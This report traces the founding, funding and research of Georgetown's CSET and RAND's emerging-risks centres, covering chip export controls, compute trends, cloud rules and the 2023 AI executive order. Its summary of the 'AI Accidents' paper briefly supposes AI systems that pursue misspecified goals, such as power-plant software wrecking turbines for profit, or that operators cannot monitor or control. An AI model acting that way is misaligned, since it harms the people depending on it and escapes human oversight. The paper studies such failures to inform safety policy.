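# RAND Global and Emerging Risks and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

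## How CSET was founded and what it studied under Jason Matheny, 2019 to 2021

RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are American research groups that advise the US government on advanced artificial intelligence, among other subjects. RAND, the older and far larger institution, is a nonprofit that works mainly on government contracts and also takes philanthropic gifts. Its Global and Emerging Risks division studies threats to civilisation and global security, including advanced AI, biological threats and rivalry between states. CSET is a policy research centre in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service in Washington, founded in January 2019.

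Jason Matheny founded CSET and has run RAND since July 2022. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, paid for CSET's launch and later for much of RAND's work on advanced AI. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna do most of their giving through the foundation. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. Part of that movement prioritizes risks from advanced AI.

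### Matheny before CSET

Matheny worked in public health before moving to national security. *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile on RAND's own website, traces the change to two moments. As a student in Chicago, planning to become an architect, he read in a World Bank report that about 2.5 million people a year, most of them children, were dying of diseases that vaccines prevent. Several years later, he was working on HIV prevention in India when news came that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now seemed that somebody would eventually be able to rebuild it. He wrote to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and Marshall invited him to Washington.

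He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, to work on detecting biological weapons. There he oversaw a forecasting experiment that pooled the predictions of tens of thousands of ordinary people, and he became director in 2015. In the same RAND profile he said he hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". That ambition is unusual for an intelligence official, and it largely explains why a foundation worried about catastrophic risk trusted him.

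### The grant of January 2019

Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown $55 million over five years to start CSET. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for the foundation, announced it on 28 February 2019 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Georgetown University called CSET the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy. Helen Toner, one of the founders, later recalled in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the scale had surprised people in the field: "A whole organization? Like, four people?"

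Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, gives the fullest account of the foundation's thinking. CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, so it is not a detached assessment, but it explains the foundation's motives openly. The foundation expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, through funding or regulation, and thought the outcome would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. Good advice to policymakers therefore seemed valuable in itself.

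Open Philanthropy also thought that the national security officials CSET would advise focused too much on technological superiority. It shared this view with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and had already paid for outreach about his report *Technology Roulette*. In their view, superiority is not the same as security, because being ahead does nothing to prevent accidents or "emergent effects". Danzig used this term for properties of a whole system that cannot be found in any one part of it. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how states had adapted to new technology. For AI, Open Philanthropy had in mind arms races, and first strikes by a state that fears losing its weapons unless it uses them. It thought the single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse.

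Matheny's founding team came mostly from government and security:

- Dewey Murdick, director of data science, had worked at IARPA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.
- William Hannas, lead analyst, had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise.
- Helen Toner, director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy itself and had then studied China's AI industry from Beijing for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI.
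- Tessa Baker, director of operations, had done research at the consultancy Gartner and advised government executives.
- Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, wrote on cybersecurity and statecraft.
- Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.
- Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans and operations for cyber policy at the Pentagon.

Only Toner's listed career ran through institutions whose main interest in AI was its long-run effect on humanity. (Toner would later lead CSET.)

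Open Philanthropy listed four reservations about supporting CSET. Advice might be premature while the risks of advanced AI remained speculative. CSET might provoke early and harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. As a new organisation, it might run into unforeseen problems. It also depended heavily on Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that "were he to depart, we would need to reconsider our support", as well as its alignment with CSET's plans. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, before the five-year term ended.

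Unlike the other worries, the worry about regulation concerned harm and not just waste. Muehlhauser later illustrated the difference in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 a unit. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of doing nothing, a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and the same 40% chance of success, its expected value drops to 20 units, at $50,000 a unit. The foundation calls its approach "hits-based" giving: it tolerates many failures for the sake of a few large successes. This works well when failed grants achieve nothing, but badly when they cause harm. In 2019 the foundation judged that Matheny's caution made harm unlikely enough to justify the grant.

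### From AI risk to national competitiveness

CSET chose its subjects largely by asking officials what they needed to know. Six months in, Toner described this method in Wiblin and Harris's *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, a July 2019 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that, as the host disclosed, was also funded by CSET's largest donor. She said overworked officials had no time to work out options, so CSET would do it for them, down to details such as the visa form. In 2019 officials were asking mostly about competition with China, so CSET studied that. Toner's model was RAND in the early Cold War, when its researchers thought through nuclear deterrence.

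Asked about AI systems that could reason generally, Toner answered, "Not something that I consider in my day job", though she said they were interesting to read about at weekends. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, cared about "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. But it described CSET as a source of better advice to governments on matters such as great power technology competition, and said it would fund work on immediate issues whether or not a grantee took any interest in transformative AI. CSET had also considered studying biotechnology but left it to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins.

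CSET's first priority was talent. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Toner argued that the United States had the advantage in the competition for AI researchers and could lose it through its own mistakes. She cited patent-holder figures showing a net outflow of around 50,000 inventors from China and a net inflow of about 190,000 to the United States. The figures covered inventors in general, not AI researchers, as Toner acknowledged to Wiblin and Harris. In one project, CSET looked for changes to work visas and green cards that agencies could make without Congress.

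Toner doubted the popular claim that China's huge population gave it a decisive advantage in data. Shopping records are of little use to a system that analyzes satellite images, and the United States was well ahead in satellite and drone imagery. A separate data science team at CSET collected research papers, investment records, job postings and résumés, on the hunch that intelligence agencies were neglecting such material because it was public.

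Toner also told the commission that the United States could not keep AI within its borders, because researchers published nearly everything and the main programming tools were free. Toner suggested testing any proposal by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether it still made sense. Heavy restrictions would mostly drive the best researchers abroad. If ideas and people were the wrong things to restrict, the remaining option was to restrict the machinery.

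### Why chips

CSET broke modern AI down into computing power, algorithms and data. Computing power, or "compute", is the processing that specialised chips supply to train and run AI models. In CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann argued that controls on AI should target compute. General-purpose software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for export controls, the government rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. Chips are better targets because they are physical goods and few firms can make the best ones.

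The argument depends on AI needing the best chips, and Khan and Mann made that case in two steps, starting with chip design. An ordinary processor does calculations largely in sequence, while an AI chip does many identical calculations at once. An AI chip also stores data nearby and calculates at lower numerical precision, which takes fewer transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing). AI chips include graphics processors, which developers mostly use to train models, and custom chips for either training a model or running it afterwards. Khan and Mann put the gain over ordinary processors at tens to thousands of times, and calculated that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of improvement in ordinary processors at the historical pace.

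The second step is that older AI chips are uneconomic. Their larger transistors use more power, and the extra electricity soon costs more than the buyer saved on the chips. CSET estimated that using them raised total costs and delays at least tenfold. Training a leading system already cost up to $100 million, so a tenfold increase would keep a laboratory from competing at the frontier. A state willing to pay ten times as much could still use old chips to train a system it badly wanted.

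### Who controls the steps of chipmaking

The companion study, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, January 2021), examined the industry segment by segment to find where China depended on others. Making a chip takes three stages. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software, often licensing ready-made design blocks from other firms. A factory, or "fab", then builds the circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Finally, a plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and packages them.

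The middle stage is the hardest. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves parts of the coating in the shape of the circuit. Etching tools carve that shape into the film below, cleaning tools remove the remaining coating, and polishing flattens the surface for the next layer. A chip may have dozens of layers. Getting a chip from design to customer often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings.

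The table gives market shares from Khan and colleagues, by the location of each firm's headquarters. The "allies" column adds together South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

| Segment | Share of total value | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 29.8% | 47% | 45% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 59% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing, packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 54% | 14% |
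| Fabrication tools | 14.9% | 44% | 54% | 1% |
| Assembly and testing tools | 2.4% | 23% | 62% | 9% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | under 1% |
| Licensed design blocks | 0.9% | 52% | 44% | 2% |

Overall the United States contributed 39% of the value, its allies 53% and China 6%. Another country can exploit a buyer's small market share only if the buyer cannot go elsewhere, and for some items China could not. Khan and colleagues called these items "chokepoints" and ranked lithography first. Only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce what were then the newest chips, the "5 nanometre" generation. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next best kind, argon fluoride immersion machines. Together, the two types of machine covered every generation from 28 nanometres down. Design software and the most advanced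 factories for logic chips, the kind that do the calculating, were also chokepoints. Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC owned virtually all of those factories.

China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies to catch up. Its most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 14 nanometres but made only 6,000 wafers a month, 0.2% of world capacity at 16 nanometres or better. The Netherlands already refused to sell China extreme ultraviolet machines, and Khan and colleagues judged that this refusal alone kept Chinese fabs from going beyond 7 nanometres. Further controls on tools and materials could stop them from building advanced capacity at all.

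The same evidence showed limits to what the United States could do alone. It had no maker of advanced lithography machines and no leading-edge factory producing chips for outside customers, so it needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The figures were also for 2019, and China was gaining ground in several segments. They went by company headquarters, which are an imperfect guide to where work happens. Many American firms had large operations in China, and 22% of the world's assembly and packaging plants were there, which Khan and colleagues considered arguably a vulnerability for the United States.

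CSET's early advice was also narrower than a ban on selling chips to China. According to a summary on CSET's website, its researchers wanted China to "remain reliant" on the United States and other democracies for state-of-the-art chips. That suggests withholding the tools for making chips while still selling China at least some chips, since China could not rely on these countries for chips if they sold it none.

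This work was somewhat at odds with the reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy had complained that officials cared too much about staying ahead, and within sixteen months its grantee was telling them that America and its allies "must protect their competitive advantage" in AI chips. The two positions can be reconciled, because CSET presented the advantage as a means of making AI development stabilising and broadly beneficial, and a country that controls the supply of compute has some power to slow a race as well as to win one. But in its early chip papers, CSET worked out in detail how to keep the lead and wrote much less about how to use it for safety.

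### Early work on accidents

CSET gave some attention to accidents from the start. In 2019 it advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to build a national facility for testing AI products and to develop technical standards for their safety and reliability. That November, the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* grant added $2 million over two years for research on AI and cybersecurity, with accident risk in cyber operations as one of four subjects.

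CSET's main statement on AI failures, *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), was published in July 2021, after Matheny had left. It divides failures into three types. In a failure of robustness, a system malfunctions because its inputs are unfamiliar or corrupted. In the paper's example, an imaginary American missile defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar and order a retaliatory strike. In a failure of specification, a system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In one scenario, software that runs power plants for profit ignores wear on the turbines and wrecks dozens of them in a heat wave. In a failure of assurance, operators cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

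Arnold and Toner thought accidents were more likely where systems are complex, events move fast and competitors pressure each other to deploy. They recommended that the government help companies share information about accidents and near misses, fund more safety research, invest in standards and testing, and work with other countries. The missile scenario resembles what Danzig and Open Philanthropy had feared. But all the scenarios use technology that existed or soon would, and Arnold and Toner did not discuss the possibility of an AI system far more capable than those of 2021.

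Cross-references among these papers show at least six CSET publications on chips by early 2021 and three on AI safety by that July: *AI Accidents* and two introductory papers on key concepts. This count is partial and doesn't show what share of CSET's total output these topics made up, but it fits Toner's account that the centre followed its audience's questions.

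## From CSET to the White House and RAND, 2021 to 2024

Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021 and worked there until June 2022. He led policy on technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Dewey Murdick, who had run CSET's data science team, succeeded him at Georgetown.

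Other CSET staff went into government. In August 2021 CSET announced that former staff were working for both of those White House offices and for Congress, and that some current staff held government fellowships. The centre regarded this as an achievement because it aimed to prepare staff for such posts as well as to publish research.

### Ben Buchanan and the chip controls

Ben Buchanan, the Georgetown professor who directed CSET's CyberAI project, was one of those who went. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes records the outlet obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits, to hire Buchanan to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits,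 and the government reimbursed the university each month. Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's time in the White House, although Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The news site Semafor, quoted in the Washington Examiner, called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's effort to restrict chip exports. That is a journalist's judgement about the effort as a whole. The personnel records the Washington Examiner describes concern Buchanan's hiring and pay, and do not show which parts of the rules he shaped. Matheny had left government about four months before the controls came out.

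The controls only partly matched CSET's published advice. They restricted chipmaking tools, as Khan and colleagues had recommended. They also cut China off from the best AI chips, though CSET had wanted China to keep relying on democracies for those chips.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion" rule, which was much wider than the 2022 controls and limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule that May, but the withdrawal did not apply to the 2022 controls. The Washington Examiner's article could give the impression that it did, because it goes straight from Buchanan's work on sales to China to the withdrawal of "the rule restricting chip exports".

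Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethical requirement and had taken direction only from the president and his senior aides. He added that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the same law to hire AI experts.

### Matheny at RAND

RAND's board named Matheny president and chief executive in June 2022, after a search committee considered nearly 200 people, and he started on 5 July (RAND, 2022). According to RAND's profile of him, he arrived with three priorities, which were to make democracies more competitive, prevent technological disaster, and counter "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the shrinking role of facts in American public life.

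RAND was very different from CSET, with nearly 2,000 employees, more than $350 million a year in revenue, and government clients who set most of its questions. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a 2023 interview with Schneider, Matheny said of clients, "they own the question. We own the results." But he thought RAND persuaded them to ask a better question perhaps a third of the time.

Schneider pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given Matheny much more latitude at CSET. Matheny agreed that unrestricted money made up a smaller share of RAND's budget, but he thought the amount was at least as large as CSET's, thanks to foundations and to ambitious projects for clients such as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. One result was a new fellowship in technology and security policy, whose fellows could spend about 80% of their time on subjects they chose and the rest on analysis for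 policymakers.

RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division probably took shape in 2023, about a year after Matheny arrived. RAND's description of the division gives no founding date, but other sources help to date its two "inaugural centers". The Technology and Security Policy Center, which studied how AI and biotechnology change competition and threats between countries, existed by 19 September 2023, when its director, Jeff Alstott, testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The Meselson Center worked mainly on biological threats. In December 2023 its director, Sella Nevo, told the technology news site VentureBeat that it was RAND's youngest centre and had only a handful of researchers. On 1 October 2025 RAND merged the two centres into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which Nevo directs.

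### Whether the money followed Matheny

In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned that it would reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. That support did not shrink after March 2021, but the foundation did give new money to RAND after July 2022. The RAND money fits the idea that the foundation was mainly backing Matheny himself, but if so, its support for CSET should also have shrunk.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
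|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | Further support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million | General support, over three years |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training, research fund |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, graduate school, new China centre |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Training, research fund |
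| 2024 (probably July) | RAND | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |

The August 2021 grant is the best evidence on CSET. Open Philanthropy said it added to the original support, particularly for work on security and AI. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna also give, dates the award to five months after Matheny's departure. The grant was worth about $13 million a year, on top of a founding grant that averaged $11 million a year and still had more than two years to run. Murdick told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that this one was "validation funding" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). By then CSET had more than 50 full-time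 staff and had produced over 120 reports, so the foundation could judge it on its work instead of relying on its founder's reputation.

Matheny's move did bring money to RAND. Open Philanthropy's five gifts totaled $29.5 million over two years, all to be spent at Matheny's discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, the foundation made the first gift because it admired Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and thought RAND was well placed to use the money. Open Philanthropy repeated this praise when it gave $2.5 million in 2024. Luke Muehlhauser recommended at least three of the gifts, and Open Philanthropy credits the August 2024 gift to a colleague, Trevor Levin.

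Matheny spent only part of this money on AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* lists the Pardee RAND Graduate School and a centre for China studies among the uses of the largest gift, although the foundation files the whole sum under risks from advanced AI. The money mattered less to RAND as a whole than to CSET. The $16 million RAND received in 2023 was less than 5% of its annual revenue, whereas CSET could hardly have existed without Open Philanthropy. The money mattered far more to RAND's new centres than to the rest of RAND, because they were small and depended on gifts.

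Published totals for Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET differ. The Washington Examiner says the foundation gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, which equals the $55 million founding grant plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021. The foundation's records list three grants totalling $101.92 million. The increase CSET announced is about $3 million more than the August award, and neither CSET nor the foundation explains the gap. The grant records are the better guide because they list each award separately.

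### Who moved between the two

Few people are known to have moved directly between CSET and RAND. Igor Mikolic-Torreira went from RAND to CSET, where he was the first director of analysis. CSET's *Our Team* now lists him as a non-resident senior scholar. Matheny went from CSET to RAND, but spent more than a year in the White House in between. The CSET directory mostly gives current titles, not past employers, so there may have been other moves.

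Government was the more common link. Alstott, who built RAND's technology centre, did not come from CSET. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, says he had worked in the intelligence agencies, at the National Security Council and at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He and Matheny were colleagues at both White House offices, and both joined RAND in 2022.

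The Horizon Institute for Public Service provided another route by placing fellows with knowledge of emerging technology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, including RAND. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress, six with Democrats, and others at the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House.

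These placements raise a harder question about donors than Buchanan's did, because a nonprofit can pay its fellows' salaries while they work in government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. One Horizon fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for their views and lets the host office direct their work. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of both export controls and effective altruism.

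### The 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards for AI. It also required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could pose serious security risks, to report to the government on their training and safety tests. They also had to report how they protected their model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

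RAND contributed to the order. According to the Washington Examiner's article on Horizon, Matheny said at an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that the White House was expected to issue the following week. The dispute is over how much RAND contributed. In December 2023 Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. These accounts could both be true, since outside advisers can submit recommendations as draft text, which officials then accept, rewrite or drop.

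Nevo told VentureBeat that RAND had given policymakers research and analysis for decades, and that Politico had written about this "with a conspiratorial tone." He said that neither he nor the Meselson Center had been directly involved in the order or aware of it, though their work might have indirectly influenced parts unrelated to security. He also pointed out that the provisions on protecting model weights came from voluntary commitments made months before RAND's report on the subject. But Nevo was speaking for the Meselson Center, and Politico's main claim was about Alstott, who ran the other center.

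Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the matter in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He asked RAND to explain its role, to name everyone who had worked on the order and to identify any staff whom another organisation had paid since January 2021. As his main new evidence, he wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. He was citing Alstott's testimony, given six weeks before the signing. The overlap fits Politico's account but does not prove that RAND wrote the provisions. Officials could have drawn on the testimony, or Alstott could have been recommending ideas that the White House already favoured.

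Cruz also wrote that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this was out of date. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they choose a growing share of its board. Cruz cited Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a September 2023 page that names Matheny among the first trustees. Matheny stepped down that December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to a company notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Cruz's concern remains despite the mistake, because Matheny was still a trustee in October 2023, when RAND was advising on an order that would regulate Anthropic.

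The letter also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, though the funder and its grantees did have ties to both companies. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Muehlhauser, who recommended money for both CSET and RAND, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, and Helen Toner of CSET had both been on OpenAI's board.

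Much of the letter separately accused the Biden administration of using AI policy to censor speech, and RAND of having already helped it do so on social media. Cruz's evidence included Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation. Taxpayers funded that research, so the contracts are not evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence.

Critics infer from these grants, jobs and board seats that the donors shaped federal policy. Cruz went further, arguing that large AI companies were using the arrangement to hold back competitors. None of the published evidence shows Open Philanthropy asking CSET, RAND or Buchanan for a particular rule. Even the Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that such ties don't mean the donors dictated anyone's opinions. But donors who choose the right people don't need to give them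 instructions. Open Philanthropy picked Matheny, knowing his views on catastrophic risk, and let him decide how to spend the money at RAND. That kind of influence would leave no written orders, so their absence is only weak evidence that the donors had no effect on policy.

The case for a financial motive is weaker, because Open Philanthropy was funding CSET out of concern about advanced AI two years before Anthropic first raised money.

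## What each published on compute, model theft and biological weapons from 2022

In January 2022, six months before Matheny arrived at RAND, CSET published *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), which forecast that AI developers would soon have to rely less on adding compute. Researchers at OpenAI had found that the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. Starting from that trend, Lohn and Musser worked out when money, chips or engineering would run short.

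CSET's "AI and Compute" measures compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion calculations a second, which would take a laptop about a year. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640. At Google's rental prices, each petaFLOPS-day cost about $450, so GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million. If compute use had kept growing on trend, the largest model would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. The cost would have reached $3.5 billion by October 2022 and passed US gross domestic product in June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost of the largest model would still double about every four months and would pass GDP by May 2027.

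Chips would run out at about the same time. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would need every such chip in the world for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would move that date by only a year. They thought the hardest limit was arguably coordination, because the largest models no longer fit on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 model, used 4,480 chips, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. At that scale, traffic between chips can slow the calculation.

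Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, and it did. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and cost a reported $78 million to train, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), less than a fortieth of what the trend implied for October 2022. Compute still grew very fast, doubling every six months according to Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which used data up to 2022.

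Their advice to policymakers has held up less well. They wanted Washington to focus on attracting and training researchers rather than outspending rivals on compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari observed that frontier AI governance relied increasingly on controlling access to compute.

CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* made a broader case against treating compute as an "all-purpose lever", based partly on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. This is in tension with Khan and Mann's argument, which CSET published two years before Lohn and Musser's paper, that controls on AI should target compute. The two can be reconciled to some extent, because most researchers never train a frontier model and export controls matter most to the few organisations that do.

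### American chips in Chinese military contracts

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, published in June 2022, looked for AI chips in 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies had published in 2020. The researchers found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. Four American companies (Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi) had designed nearly all of them, and the researchers found no orders for high-end AI chips designed in China.

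Ninety-seven chips is very few, given that Megatron-Turing alone used 4,480. The records cover one year and include only what the military chose to publish, so although they are good evidence of whose chips it preferred, they reveal almost nothing about how much computing power it had.

CSET said the policy questions involved too many unknowns for a confident answer, but it recommended controls based on a chip's technical features, whoever was buying, and thought they would work only if allies joined in. It expected controls on particular buyers to have gaps, because the Chinese military often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips themselves. It thought an embargo on all chips for China would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. The October 2022 controls, issued four months later, set performance thresholds for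 chips, though this doesn't show that officials got the idea from CSET.

### Renting chips through the cloud

Those controls covered shipping chips but not renting them, so a Chinese company could still train a model on controlled chips in someone else's data centre. In 2023, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published a two-part study, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, on whether the government could close this gap.

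The difficulty was legal. American export rules apply to goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department regards cloud computing as a service. The department could act only through its power over "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies and anybody located in the United States. CSET and CNAS worked through two ways of using that power:

- A broad control would stop US persons from giving anyone in China access to an advanced chip.
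- A narrow control would stop them from providing any cloud computing, on advanced chips or ordinary ones, to China's military, security and intelligence services.

Both controls had the same loopholes. A French company with a data centre in Indonesia could serve a Chinese customer freely as long as no US person took part in the sale. American providers had no duty to find out who or where their customers were, and would be liable only if the government later discovered that they had known. Under the broad control, Chinese customers could also rent larger numbers of weaker chips to make up the difference.

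CSET therefore advised against the broad control but thought something more targeted might be feasible. It advised against cloud controls on Chinese customers again in January 2024, when the Commerce Department asked for public comments. CSET (2024) thought that few Chinese developers were yet renting chips abroad, though it admitted that public data were limited. It also expected Chinese data law and fear of spying to keep military users at home. It therefore saw little benefit in a ban, and it expected several drawbacks. Microsoft, Amazon and Google held about two-thirds of the world cloud market, and a ban would push customers towards foreign rivals such as the Indian company Yotta, which had already ordered 16,000 of Nvidia's best chips. A ban would also enlarge the market for Chinese chips and make it harder for American officials to see what Chinese developers were doing.

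Lennart Heim and Janet Egan had replied to the same consultation a month earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), they argued that the cloud allows more flexible and precise control than exporting chips does. A cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip once it has shipped. They had also proposed in 2023 that cloud providers identify their largest customers, much as banks must. A provider would check who was behind any rental above a set amount of compute and report the riskiest cases to the government. Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Egan was a student at Harvard, so these were not RAND positions, though Heim soon co-authored a RAND paper on chips.

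CSET agreed that a compute threshold was probably the best available way to detect someone training a large model. But a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several providers. A provider would also struggle to tell whether a model was dangerous, because some abilities are discovered only through extensive testing after training.

The disagreement was mostly about how many Chinese developers would use foreign data centres, and CSET had said the number might grow as the chips available inside China fell further behind. Policy stayed in line with CSET's advice for a while, and in June 2026 cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers (CNAS, 2026). By then opinion was moving towards Heim and Egan's position. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argued that a government set on keeping frontier AI from China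 would eventually have to restrict the cloud as well, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access.

### Controls inside the chip

On 18 January 2024, the day after CSET submitted its comments, RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), which took a different approach and considered building the restriction into the chip itself. The paper's subtitle refers to exempting chips from export controls. If a chip could enforce limits on its own use, the United States might safely sell it to buyers who could not otherwise have it.

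One mechanism is an operating licence, a digitally signed permit that covers a limited time or amount of work. A protected part of the chip checks for the permit, and when it runs out, the chip stops working properly until the issuer renews it. A smuggled chip would therefore soon be of little use. The other mechanism lets each chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others, so the buyer can run ordinary programs but cannot join thousands of chips together to train a frontier model. It uses the coordination problem that Lohn and Musser described as a means of control.

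Both mechanisms fail if the chip's owner, who has physical access to it, can disable them. Kulp and colleagues therefore examined how attackers might defeat the mechanisms and how designers could protect them. CNAS (2024) suggested starting with chips on which tampering leaves permanent traces, which is enough where inspectors can visit periodically. Later chips could resist tampering well enough to make inspections less important. Kulp also helped write *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which adds mechanisms that would let governments or auditors see how a developer is using its chips.

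Two years after the RAND paper, much of this was still at the design stage. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative, and thought engineers had largely neglected the ones in policy proposals. Congress had meanwhile taken up the Chip Security Act, a bill to combat the smuggling of American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that controls on hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI.

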